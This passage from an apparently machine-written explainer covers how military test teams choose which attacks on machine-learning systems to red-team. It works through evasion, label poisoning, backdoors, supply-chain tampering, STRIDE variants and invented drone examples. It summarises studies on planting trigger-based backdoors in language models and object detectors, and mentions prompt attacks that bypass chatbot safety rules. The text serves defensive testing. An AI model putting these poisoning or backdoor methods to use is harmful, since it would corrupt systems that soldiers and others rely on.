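# Choosing which attacks to test on military machine learning: threat modeling and likelihood-consequence scoring

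## What a test team has to choose, and why it cannot try every attack

Threat modeling means writing down what a system has to protect, who might attack it, how, and why. The written account is called a threat model. Military test teams use it to decide which attacks to try on a system before soldiers depend on it. A red team is the group of testers who then attack the system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

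Machine learning makes it harder to choose which attacks to test. Developers write a conventional program's rules by hand, but to build a machine-learning model they collect examples, such as aerial photographs with the vehicles marked, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers match the marks. An enemy can therefore attack the examples, the procedure, the finished model or the scene in front of the camera, and no team has time to try every attack. Teams usually score each attack by how likely it is and how much harm it would do, then test the highest-scoring attacks first. For military machine learning, however, there are almost no recorded attacks from which to estimate likelihood.

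### The pipeline and the attacks on it

The machine-learning pipeline runs from collecting and labeling data, through training, to packaging, deploying, using and updating a model. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) divides development into four phases. Developers first specify the inputs, the outputs and the measures of success. They then prepare the data, which includes removing flawed records and checking labels. Next, they train the model on one part of the data and use a second part, the validation set, to guide the training. Finally, they assess the trained model on a test set before it is deployed.

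Three stages are enough for planning attacks, because each one exposes the system to different people. Those who collect or label the examples can attack at the data stage. Those who supply the software, the computers or the base model (a ready-made model that developers adapt to their own task) can attack at the training stage. Anyone who can reach the model file on its way to the field, or put something in front of the sensor, can attack at the deployment stage.

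Evasion attacks happen at the deployment stage. The attacker changes what the model senses, without altering the model itself, so that it gives a wrong output. A crew can do this without touching a computer, for example by draping a specially printed net over a fuel truck so that a drone's detector reports empty ground.

Poisoning means altering training data or labels so that the trained model misbehaves. If a labeler marks one type of missile launcher as a civilian truck in several thousand images, a detector trained on them may miss that launcher wherever it appears. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for systems that contain artificial intelligence, defines data poisoning more broadly, to include the data used for validation and testing. This matters to testers because someone who corrupts the test set can make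 a damaged model look sound.

A backdoor is a planted fault that shows only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a detector might find every vehicle except those with an orange square on the roof. Ordinary accuracy tests will miss this because test images are unlikely to contain the orange square. The term "backdoor" refers to the effect, whether an attacker plants it through poisoned labels, through a tampered base model or by swapping the model file in an update.

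Other attacks steal information without changing the model's behavior. In model extraction, an adversary reconstructs a model, typically by sending it many inputs and recording the outputs. The adversary can then try hundreds of net patterns on the copy before printing one.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of techniques for attacking artificial intelligence. A team can use the catalog to find gaps in its own list of attacks, but the catalog does not show how often anyone attacks military systems.

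### Why the list outruns the time

Even a single attack has too many versions to test. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many components that use artificial intelligence. Small changes in the input can change the output, the output depends on the training data in complicated ways, and an image model may have hundreds of millions of parameters. Testers therefore have trouble generalizing from the cases they tried. If one net pattern fails to fool a detector over desert at noon, that is weak evidence about a different pattern over farmland at dusk.

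Attackers can also combine attacks. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), from the Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense), directs planners to assess, where applicable, what happens when an attacker exploits several weaknesses at once. With four attacks, testing each one alone and every combination makes fifteen cases.

Test results also go out of date. The same manual treats new software releases, changed components and new methods of attack as reasons to assess the risks again. The guidebook adds that a machine-learning program may have to keep test teams and equipment after fielding, when another program could have let them go. If a detector receives a new model every few months, evidence that an attack failed against an earlier model may not apply to the current one.

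The other limit is a shortage of skilled people. The Department of War calls for test strategies to account for "low-supply but high-demand" cyber test teams and for laboratories and ranges that take a long time to arrange. More money would ease this shortage but would not reduce the number of possible net patterns.

### Three quantities inside one risk score

The basic formula treats risk as likelihood combined with consequence. Consequence is the harm that a successful attack does to the mission or to people. Likelihood is more slippery, because people use the word for two different chances: that an adversary attempts the attack, and that the attack works once attempted. The second is the conditional success probability. Written out, with multiplication as the way of combining them:

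$$\text{expected mission loss} = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}) \times C$$

The vertical bar means "given", and $C$ is the share of mission capability that a successful attack removes, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Both probabilities need a stated period, such as one mission or one year of service, because a figure like "a ten percent chance of poisoning" is meaningless without one.

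A hypothetical example shows why the probability of an attempt, the probability of success and the damage should be kept separate. Over one year, an adversary has a 50% chance of attempting the first attack, which has a 20% chance of working if attempted and would remove 30% of the mission. The second attack has a 5% chance of being attempted and a 60% chance of working, and would remove the whole mission. The expected loss is 3% of the mission for both, so a list sorted by expected loss would rank them equally, even though the second would do more damage if it worked.

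A test can break the tie. If the red team finds that the first attack works 80 percent of the time, its expected loss rises to 0.12. The second attack's attempt probability limits its expected loss to 0.05, even if the attack always succeeds. But that probability is a guess, and if it is too low by a factor of ten, the ranking reverses.

A red team can estimate how likely an attack is to succeed once attempted by attacking the system repeatedly, and it can observe much of the consequence by letting a simulated mission continue after the attack. It learns nothing about how likely an adversary is to attempt the attack, because the red team decides in advance to carry it out.

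Testers sometimes skip a step, such as gaining first access, to study the later ones, which the Department of War calls using a white card. The success rate they measure then applies only to an adversary who has already completed that step. For an adversary no more skilled than the testers, this rate is an upper limit on the conditional success probability, which may be much lower.

### What US policy asks of the team

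The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation* (DoDI 5000.89, 2020) requires program managers to work out how an enemy could exploit a system through cyber attack and to use the answer to design tests. They must also assess how cyber attacks would affect the system's mission, in what is called a mission-based cyber risk assessment, to find the parts and interfaces that need specific attention. The instruction gives the example of a cyber table top, a discussion exercise in which one team carries out a mission on paper and another attacks it.

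The requirement still applies. In September 2026, the 2020 document was still listed in *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of instructions. However, GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reported that as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its test policies for weapon systems.

Under the 2026 cyber manual (DoW Manual 5000.103, in effect since February 25, 2026), a working group uses the assessment to prioritize components, subsystems and interfaces for testing according to the projected effect on the mission. The minimum inputs include threat intelligence on the adversary's capability, opportunity and intent, a description of where the system is open to attack, known vulnerabilities, earlier test results and mission scenarios. These inputs correspond to most of the formula. Intent affects the probability of an attempt, capability and opportunity affect both probabilities,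 and the mission scenarios supply the consequence. The department lets each program choose its method, provided the method includes analysis of attack paths, a risk assessment and a wargame with people playing both sides.

The manual also limits how far a team may rely on its ranking. Assessments are to "inform, and not limit" later testing, and test plans have to account for the adversary's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. A team that ranks attacks only by expected loss, multiplying likelihood by consequence, could miss this requirement. A rare attack that would end the mission can score low even though it may be the most dangerous course of action.

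Operational testing, which examines a system under realistic conditions of use, has a separate manual from December 2024 (DoD Manual 5000.101). The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Mission-based risk assessments also inform the scope of these tests. For live fire testing, which examines survival and lethality under realistic attack, the Department of Defense requires testers to include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation (querying a system to obtain information) and extraction. Where live fire rules apply, a program therefore cannot omit poisoning because it scored low, but it can still choose which poisoning attack to try, how thoroughly, and in which test event.

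### A drone with four possible attacks

The following example and its numbers are invented. A drone carries a vehicle detector with a recall of 0.90, which means that in 100 looks at vehicles it detects the vehicle 90 times on average. Subcontractors label the training images. The developer built the detector on a base model downloaded from the internet, and the drone receives new model files in the field.

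The test team works during development and has 20 tester-weeks, where a tester-week is one person's work for one week. Its threat model contains four candidate attacks.

| Attack | Stage | What the team would do | Tester-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Camouflage patterns | Deployment | Put printed patterns on vehicles and fly over them at several heights and times of day | 6 |
| (b) Wrong labels from a subcontractor | Data | Insert wrong labels into a copy of the training data, retrain and compare | 10 |
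| (c) Tampered base model | Training | Plant a backdoor in the base model and check whether it survives the developer's own training | 8 |
| (d) Altered model file in an update | Deployment | Change a model file and see whether the drone accepts and runs it | 4 |

The labeling test costs the most partly because the team has to retrain the model more than once. Training twice on identical data can produce two different models, and the Department of Defense tells operational testers to plan for this possibility. Repeating the run lets the team separate the effect of the wrong labels from the ordinary variation between runs.

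All four tests together need 28 weeks. Leaving out only the camouflage brings the total to 22, and leaving out only the update brings it to 24, so neither cut is enough. If the team runs each test in full or not at all, three plans fit the budget and have no room for another test:

- camouflage, labels and update, which use all 20 weeks;
- camouflage, base model and update, which use 18;
- labels and base model, which also use 18.

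The team therefore has to choose mostly between examining the labeling subcontractor and examining the downloaded base model. It can do both only by giving up the two smaller tests, and one of those covers the attack that requires the least from an enemy, who needs only something printed and a vehicle to hang it on.

### No frequency to count

An insurer calculates how often trucks crash by dividing the number of crashes by the number of trucks on the road. The result is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a known number of comparable cases. The drone team would like base rates for its four attacks but cannot get them.

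The top of the fraction is close to zero because almost no attacks on machine learning in fielded military systems are on public record. Attacks could be more common than the record suggests, since a government that suffered one would have good reason to keep it secret, and a government that carried one out would have even more reason. Some victims may not know they were attacked. A detector trained on corrupted labels misses vehicles, but even a healthy detector misses them in ten of every hundred looks in the example.

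Calculating an attack rate also requires the number of systems that an adversary could have attacked and how long they were exposed, and armed forces do not publish these figures for their detectors. Civilian incidents are more numerous, but a criminal who tampers with a public model to make money has different aims and means from an intelligence service preparing for a war, so it is unclear how much of any civilian rate would apply to military systems.

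Analysts have to use something else in place of the count, such as ranges elicited from experts or evidence of what an adversary is able and willing to do. The missing count mainly affects the estimate of how likely an attempt is, the one quantity the team cannot get from its own work. The team could spend ten weeks on the labels and learn how the detector performs when five percent of them are wrong, but it would not learn whether anyone would pay a labeler to enter wrong ones.

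## Listing possible attacks stage by stage with STRIDE

The drone team in the example already had four attacks to choose between. A team without such a list can produce one with STRIDE, a popular method that Microsoft developed in 1999, according to *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls for Complex Cyberphysical Systems*. The letters stand for six classes of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst diagrams how data moves through the system, then checks for each class of threat wherever data enters from outside. The analyst works from the system's design, so the lack of recorded attacks doesn't prevent this step.

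### Drawing the system and asking six questions

The drawing is a data-flow diagram. Boxes stand for the people, programs and stores that handle data, and arrows stand for the data passing between them. The diagram can be fairly rough. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* starts with a high-level diagram of a demonstration system called Husky AI and uses it to find attacks to carry out later.

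For the drone, arrows run both ways between the developer and the labeling subcontractor, from the base model's publisher to the developer, and from the developer through a ground station to the drone. On board, the camera sends images to the detector, which sends reports to an operator.

The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data passes from less trusted to more trusted parties. A first drawing would probably have three: where the labels come back, where the base model comes in, and where the drone accepts an update. Asking the six STRIDE questions at each boundary gives 18 cells. The entries below are invented, like the rest of the example.

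| Question | Data: labels come back | Training: base model comes in | Deployment: drone accepts an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: can someone pose as another? | An outsider logs in as a labeler | A copycat site poses as the publisher | A false ground station contacts the drone |
| Tampering: can someone alter something? | A labeler marks launchers as civilian trucks | Someone plants a backdoor | Someone swaps the model file |
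| Repudiation: can someone deny an action? | Labelers share one account | The developer keeps no record of the version | The drone keeps no log of installed files |
| Information disclosure: can something leak? | The subcontractor leaks the images | An enemy learns which base model to practice on | An enemy copies the model from an intercepted update |
| Denial of service: can someone stop the work? | Someone deletes the labels | A corrupt download halts training | Someone jams updates, so the drone keeps an old model |
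| Elevation of privilege: can someone gain permissions? | A labeling account can also edit the test set | Code hidden in the file runs with the developer's permissions | Someone allowed to send maps can also replace models |

Many of these cells don't need a red team. For example, an engineer can check in an afternoon whether a labeling account can edit the test set, and remove that access the same day. The red team should save its time for questions that depend on how the model behaves, such as how many wrong labels it takes before the detector starts to miss launchers.

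### A painted vehicle crosses no boundary

Three of the team's four attacks are in the tampering row: wrong labels, the tampered base model and the altered update. The fourth, camouflage, is not in the table. An enemy who hangs a printed net on a fuel truck or paints a pattern on the truck does not log in to anything, change any files or gain any permissions. The enemy owns the net and the truck, and the camera works as its makers intended.

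Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, listed eleven deliberate attacks and judged that seven of them do not violate the traditional notion of access or authorization. One is fooling a model with physical objects, such as 3D-printed eyewear that defeats facial recognition. Another is poisoning, because the attacker may be an ordinary user whose contributions are used for training, as with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned partly from its users' conversations. A dishonest labeler also has permission to enter labels, but the table still includes that attack because the trust boundary marks the subcontractor as less trusted, whatever permissions its staff hold.

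Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on threat modeling, disputed some of this in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog. In one *Failure Modes* scenario, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model misreads it, supposedly without special privileges. Shostack sketched the hospital's system and pointed out that the attacker would need privileges to write the altered file back into the store of clinical images. Altering the file is also tampering. A diagram showing the attacker's position in the system would have made this clear. Even so, he does not generally expect analysts using STRIDE to discover such attacks without special training.

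His argument works for X-rays because there is a file store to break into, whereas the net reaches the detector through the lens. The natural reply is to draw the lens as a trust boundary too, since the enemy partly controls the scene in front of it and the image goes straight into a system that soldiers rely on. This adds a fourth column to the table, where the STRIDE categories now yield attacks. Under spoofing, a fuel truck passes for empty ground, or a plywood decoy passes for a tank. Under denial of service, fifty decoys swamp the operator with reports. On this view, the fault was in the incomplete first diagram, not in STRIDE. Shostack argues much the same about training data. He was puzzled that Microsoft called for a change in how people view trust boundaries, since he sees the job as keeping track of all of them.

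The reply is right that a team that draws the lens as a boundary will list camouflage as an attack. Drawing it helps much less with deciding what to do next, because the other boundaries have rules that someone can enforce, such as requiring a login or a digital signature on a file, and the lens has none. After examining deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that a vision system should reject painted, printed or projected objects as invalid input, much as a web form rejects forbidden characters. But they conceded that for many systems nobody has defined valid input, that the large image datasets do not label printed objects differently from real ones, and that an attacker may be able to fool the filter as well.

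The military case is harder still because soldiers have long covered vehicles with nets, mud and branches. A useful detector has to find the vehicles anyway, so no rule could treat a net as invalid input. The team has to test how the detector performs, and the table's single cell for tampering at the lens covers every pattern that anyone could print.

Evtimov and colleagues found that when they showed vision systems physical objects made to mislead them, the predictions varied widely from one video frame to the next. The drone team should therefore score whole passes over a vehicle rather than single stills. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system, and they judged unsophisticated attacks more probable than carefully optimized ones. They gave no counts for either observation. Still, the team could include an unsophisticated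 attack, such as an ordinary tarpaulin, in a six-week camouflage test with almost no extra effort.

### STRIDE adapted to machine learning

Microsoft's own adaptation is a set of review questions and a catalog of attacks. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told engineers to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and whoever provides it. The review therefore focuses on detection and recovery, with questions such as "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" The drone's developer would need to be able to trace a wrong label to the person who entered it, remove that person's work and return to an earlier model. They also suggested collecting news stories about attacks on similar products, which is sound advice for an online service but nearly useless for a weapon.

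The catalog pairs each attack on machine learning with a conventional parallel, but the pairings don't always fit well. Marshall and colleagues wrote that altering a model's input is not necessarily an access violation or an elevation of privilege. A few lines later they gave remote elevation of privilege as the parallel for one version of this attack, reasoning that the attacker now controls the model. If the attacker wants any wrong answer rather than a particular one, the parallel becomes a temporary denial of service. Shostack would call the X-ray version tampering. Since competent people classify the same attack differently, a team should use the classes as prompts for finding attacks. The number of entries in each class would mostly reflect how people classify attacks, not where the danger lies.

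Two separate methods go by the name STRIDE-AI. The older one comes from Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI* (2021), and they extended it the following year in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). They begin with assets, meaning everything that the pipeline creates or uses, such as raw images, labels or the trained model. For each asset the analyst applies failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique with military origins:

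1. Write down what the asset is for and what it depends on.
2. List the ways in which it can fail.
3. Match each failure to the security property that it damages.
4. Look up the STRIDE class that corresponds to the property: spoofing for authenticity, tampering for integrity, and so on.

Labeled data fails when enough items go missing, or when someone adds enough false items or changes enough labels. These failures damage authenticity and integrity, so the analyst looks for spoofing and tampering. Starting from the ways data can fail can also reveal targets that a boundary diagram does not show. For example, the validation set, which guides training, may never leave the developer's own network, but Mauri and Damiani warn that changing even one item in it may raise the measured error and stop training too early.

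They tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures for a solar power company. Devices at the power stations sign their sensor readings, so the analyst could cross injecting false readings off the list of attacks. Changing the labels stayed on the list because the company adds them after the devices sign the data. The drone developer could overlook the same attack by trusting signed aerial images. A signature would show that an image came from the right camera and had not been altered since, but not whether the labeler could be trusted.

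Mauri and Damiani define authorization to mean that only authorized parties can present inputs to the model. A company can enforce that for a service on its own network, but the definition doesn't work for a drone's detector, because anyone who drives into view presents an input.

The newer method appeared in May 2026 in *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), which does not cite the older one. The method is designed for generative AI and gives each STRIDE class a new meaning. Spoofing becomes impersonating a model, tampering becomes poisoning, and elevation of privilege becomes using prompts to bypass a language model's safety rules. None of the six new meanings covers evasion, although the paper recommends a software toolkit for testing it. The analyst marks "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the data-flow diagram. The paper does not define this term, but it presumably refers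 to points where data enters or leaves a model whose output nobody can fully predict. The analyst then draws attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps, and scores each threat by multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5.

The likelihood scale rates how easy an attack is, because data on how often attacks occur is missing. A threat scores 1 if it needs significant resources and has no public tools, as with poisoned model weights, and 5 if anyone can run it with an automated tool. This makes sense for a public chatbot, but a military team that borrowed the scale could give a tampered base model the lowest score even though its adversary, an intelligence service, has significant resources.

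The paper also defines a critical score inconsistently. In the text, a score of 20 or more is critical, but in the caption of the scoring matrix only scores above 20 are, which on these scales means only 25. The two definitions therefore disagree about every threat that scores 20 (four times five), including the paper's own test case.

In that case, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz sent 50 hostile prompts to a sandboxed chatbot, three times each. The attacks' success rate fell from 80 percent to 15 percent after they added defenses. But nobody listed threats for the same chatbot by another method, so the result does not show whether this version of STRIDE finds more threats than the original.

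### Two military applications

The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) offers a ready-made list of threats instead of questions. The department's Chief Information Officer issued the second version in July 2025. Its tables match threats to stages of the life cycle (design, development, deployment and use, and monitoring) and match each stage's threats to security controls, the safeguards in a standard government catalog called CNSSI 1253. The department drew the threats from interviews with its own experts, its own analysis and above all MITRE's ATLAS, which by its account covers important ways into an AI system, though not necessarily all of them.

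Each control gives testers a specific safeguard to try to defeat. If the drone program requires the drone to verify a model file before running it, the team's four-week update test becomes an attempt to get an altered file past that check. The program does not have to adopt every control in the tables. System owners choose the ones they consider appropriate and feasible and document their deviations in the security plan, and an authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A test team should read the deviations early because they show where the program has decided to go without a safeguard.

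Camouflage could also be missed here. The department leaves expectations about AI performance to a separate document, its Responsible AI Toolkit. Whether a detector finds a truck under a printed net is a question of both performance and security, so performance and security specialists could each assume the other group is handling it.

*Risk Evaluation Methodology for AI-enabled Cybersecurity in Federated Mission Networks* (Esteves, 2024), a master's thesis, uses STRIDE itself. Federated Mission Networks are a NATO concept for joining the networks of allied forces for an operation. For nine AI tools that detect or respond to intrusions on these networks, Esteves rated the likelihood and impact of each of the six STRIDE classes of threat. The ratings follow a method from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. The tools are not weapons, but the same procedure would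 also work for a weapon.

Esteves analyzed four of the tools in detail and assessed the other five partly by their similarity to those four, so the nine ratings are not independent. He also averaged each tool's risk across classes. To use invented scores, a tool that rates 5 in all six classes has the same average as one that rates 2 in five classes and 20 in the last. Only the second has a weakness that should worry a commander, so a team choosing tests needs each tool's highest class score rather than its mean.

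### How well people find threats

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) reports that STRIDE was in use for well over a decade before anyone measured how well it works. The study had 57 final-year master's students in computer science apply STRIDE, and assessed the number of valid threats per hour and the correctness of the results. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes these measures as productivity, precision and recall. Precision is the share of listed threats that are real, and recall is the share of real threats that the analysts listed. The replication also notes that the students' results were similar to those for one variant in a controlled experiment, but that the conditions differed too much for a direct comparison.

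Measuring recall requires a complete list of threats to compare against. Researchers can prepare one for a classroom exercise, but nobody has one for a new military detector, so a team can check every threat on its list and still not know how many it missed. The team can roughly estimate that number by having two groups list threats independently and counting how many appear on both lists. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one group finds 12 threats, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second group has found 8 of the first group's 12, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the threats there are, its 10 threats imply a total of 15. The two lists together contain 14 different threats, so about one is missing.

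The estimate is reliable only if the groups overlook different things. If neither group has the special training that Shostack thought necessary, both will leave out camouflage, and the estimate will not reflect the omission. Siva Kumar and colleagues saw a cause of such shared omissions when they showed software developers and lawyers examples of machine-learning failures. The developers and lawyers often thought of familiar attacks, such as data theft, instead. At least one person in each group should therefore know how attacks on models work.

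There is less evidence from working engineers. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) noted in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* that few studies had looked at how threat modeling goes in practice. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) did so in an industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter*. Some participants assessed risk while they looked for threats, and others listed the threats first and assessed risk at the end. The two groups were equally productive at finding high-priority threats, but the first found twice as many of them and discussed in detail whether each attack was feasible. The second found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early. A single case study can't show whether the technique or the participants caused these differences, but the first group's list is more useful to a team that can test only a few attacks.

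Weighing risk from the start requires some idea of likelihood, which a military team mostly lacks, so the team could weigh consequence alone at this stage. The drone team would ask which failures would ruin the mission, such as a detector that never reports one type of launcher, and trace each back through the diagram to every boundary where someone could cause it. An attacker could cause the launcher failure through the labels, the base model, the update or the lens.

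## Attacks through data-labeling contractors and model suppliers

The labels, the base model and the updates all pass through firms that have permission to handle them. A data-flow diagram shows where these firms exchange data with the developer, but not how much harm an enemy could do by bribing a firm's employee or breaking into its network. A supplier map helps fill this gap by recording what each firm can read, what it can change, who checks its work, and whether that check is independent.

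### Who can change what

The team starts with the model file on the drone and traces each part back from firm to firm until it finds no more. In the example, the developer is also the integrator, the firm that assembles the parts into a working system. All entries below are invented.

| Firm | Can read | Can change | Who checks | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image collector | Raw images, flight places and dates | Which vehicles and scenes enter the set | The developer, for blur and coverage | Partly: the developer sees only what the collector delivers |
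| Labeling subcontractor | The images it receives | Its own labels | A second labeler at the same firm | No |
| Labeling platform | All images and labels | Any label, even after review | The platform's own staff | No |
| Base model's publisher | Nothing about the drone | The model's parameters and any code in the file | The developer, with an accuracy test | Yes, but the test cannot show a backdoor |
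| Developer (integrator) | Everything | Everything, including the test set | The government's test team | Yes, if the team has its own images |
| Update channel's operator | Model files | The file that reaches the drone | The drone, by checking a signature | Yes, if only the developer holds the signing key |

The platform, the software labelers use, is easy to overlook because it produces nothing itself. Yet someone who controls it can alter every labeler's work, while a dishonest labeler can spoil a few thousand labels. The last column needs a reason as well as a yes or no. In the row for the base model's publisher, for example, the developer's check is independent, but it is an accuracy test, which is poorly suited to finding a backdoor.

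A map of a real program should name firms as well as roles, because one firm can fill two rows or supply many programs. In September 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, asked for bids on a labeling contract called Sequoia. The agency's *NGA announces $708M data labeling RFP* (2024) describes a single-firm contract of up to seven years, the agency's largest labeling effort at that point. Enabled Intelligence, which Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) describes as five years old, won the contract in September 2025.

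The labels that Enabled Intelligence makes for NGA will train models to find targets in imagery that the military and the intelligence agencies gather, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*. Several NGA directorates and other defense and intelligence programs will use the labels. The contract includes work on NGA's part of Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for applying AI to surveillance and reconnaissance, according to GovConWire's *NGA Selects Enabled Intelligence to Provide AI/ML Data Labeling Service*. A supply chain like this has at least five kinds of party: sensor operators, the agency that buys the labels, the firm that makes them, the firms that train the models and the units that use the models.

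An adversary who corrupted a shared labeling firm could damage many programs at once. That makes the consequence greater than any single program's map would show and gives the adversary more reason to try. Payload's *Enabled Intelligence Bags $708M NGA Contract* reports that the contract also lets agencies use Enabled Intelligence's own computer vision algorithms, for instance to detect and track objects. If a program used a firm's detector to check the same firm's labels, the check would not be independent.

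### Six firms and three votes

Suppose that each of the six firms has a 5% chance of compromise over one year. This invented figure covers both the attempt and its success in getting into the firm. If the compromises are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$$

If each firm in the chain looks fairly safe, with a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 26%. This result depends heavily on the 5%, which nobody has measured. It falls to 6% if each firm's chance is 1%, and rises to 47% if each firm's chance is 10%. The 26% is also not the chance that the drone fails, since an intruder at the image collector may find nothing worth changing.

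Independence is also doubtful, because all six firms might use the same cloud provider, which would be a common cause in attack-tree terms. In the extreme case, where one break-in opens all six firms, the chance of at least one compromise drops to 5%, but the chance that two or more firms are compromised rises from about 3% to 5%. The chance of multiple compromises matters most for a program that relies on one firm to check another.

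Voting on labels has the same weakness. Many labeling projects give each image to three people and keep the majority's answer. If an adversary has a 5% chance of controlling any one labeler, and the three are independent, the chance of controlling at least two is

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.007$$

If each labeler has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, a majority vote of three cuts the risk that an adversary controls the label from 5% to 0.7%. If all three work for one employer, however, the adversary can control the vote by bribing the manager who tells them what to enter. A 5% chance of that bribe succeeding puts the risk back at 5%. Hiring from separate firms does not help if the labelers all use one platform that has its own 5% chance of compromise. The total risk is then 5.7%, which is higher than with one labeler and no platform.

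A partly corrupt workforce falls between these cases. Suppose the subcontractor has 100 labelers, ten of whom take bribes to mark launchers as civilian trucks, and 10,000 images show a launcher. If three labelers are drawn at random for each image, the bribed ones will form a majority on about 258 images. They will disagree with honest colleagues on roughly 2,700, so a developer who looks at the disagreements would notice a problem with the launcher labels. An intruder on the platform can change the result after the vote, without creating any disagreement among the labelers.

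### How many bad examples an attacker needs

Whether 258 wrong labels could do any harm depends on how much data an attacker must control. The largest experiment on this question used language models and is described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and trained the larger ones on proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

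The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share, which would make large training sets safer. The same pattern held in fine-tuning (training a ready-made model further on a smaller set of examples), even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

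A newer experiment supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but it shows that 250 are not always enough. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant backdoors in a four-billion-parameter model that operates software tools. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of whether number matters more than share. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behavior needs more poisoned examples.

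Results for images are less clear. *CIS-BA* (2025) put a backdoor into an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object and names it, using a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger. On one test video, the attack's success rate rose with the share of poisoned images and leveled off once that share passed 0.9%. The experiment varied the share by changing the number of poisoned images, so its results don't show which of the two affected the success rate.

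Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to attack a detector. They tested three detector designs on everyday photographs. Earlier attacks had seemed to make detectors mislabel marked objects nearly every time, but the detectors also reported the correct label for between 45 and 76 percent of the objects. An operator looking at a launcher, for example, could still see the correct label alongside the wrong one. When the attacker could also alter the training procedure, the detectors still reported the correct label for only about 3 percent of the objects or fewer.

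Attacks that made objects vanish gave a similar result. On two of the designs, attacks through data alone hid between 29 and 62 percent of the marked objects, while attacks that controlled training hid 97 percent or more. On the third design, the best data attacks did as well as control of training, but they cut the detector's general accuracy score from 50.4 to below 42, a loss that an ordinary test should catch. Control of training lowered that score too, to 44.4. On this evidence, whoever trains or supplies the model is more dangerous than whoever labels the images, at least where the aim is a hidden trigger.

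None of these numbers applies directly to a classified image set. An enemy can post documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them, but to reach classified images it needs a person or a machine inside the supply chain. Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of infiltrating contractors is less well studied. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million images, for about $60. That share is some 40,000 images. The estimate is relevant to a drone only through its base model, which may well have been trained on such a set.

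*AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on poisoned detectors in the military domain, rejects invisible image noise as unrealistic because armed forces closely protect their data and cameras, and considers visible patches more plausible. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider, but a labeling platform's administrator already has access to the data.

The larger gap is that the experiments used triggers, and the drone's wrong labels have none. A model can learn to output gibberish after a trigger phrase from a few hundred examples because nothing in the clean data contradicts them. If 258 images of a launcher are labeled as a truck and 9,742 are labeled as a launcher, the labels conflict and the model will probably learn the majority label. So without a trigger, the share of that launcher's images that are mislabeled should matter after all. The team can test this by retraining on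 a small and a large dataset with the same number of wrong labels, each with and without a trigger.

A smaller set is also easier to audit. If the drone's full set has 50,000 images, the 258 wrong ones are about 0.5% of it, and checking 600 images at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 25 wrong labels were enough for the attack to work, the same audit would find at least one only about a quarter of the time.

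### What a valid signature leaves open

Developers have three main ways to document where a model came from. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches the file if anyone alters it. A bill of materials lists the model's components, such as the training data, the base model and the software. A provenance record shows every change to each component and who made it.

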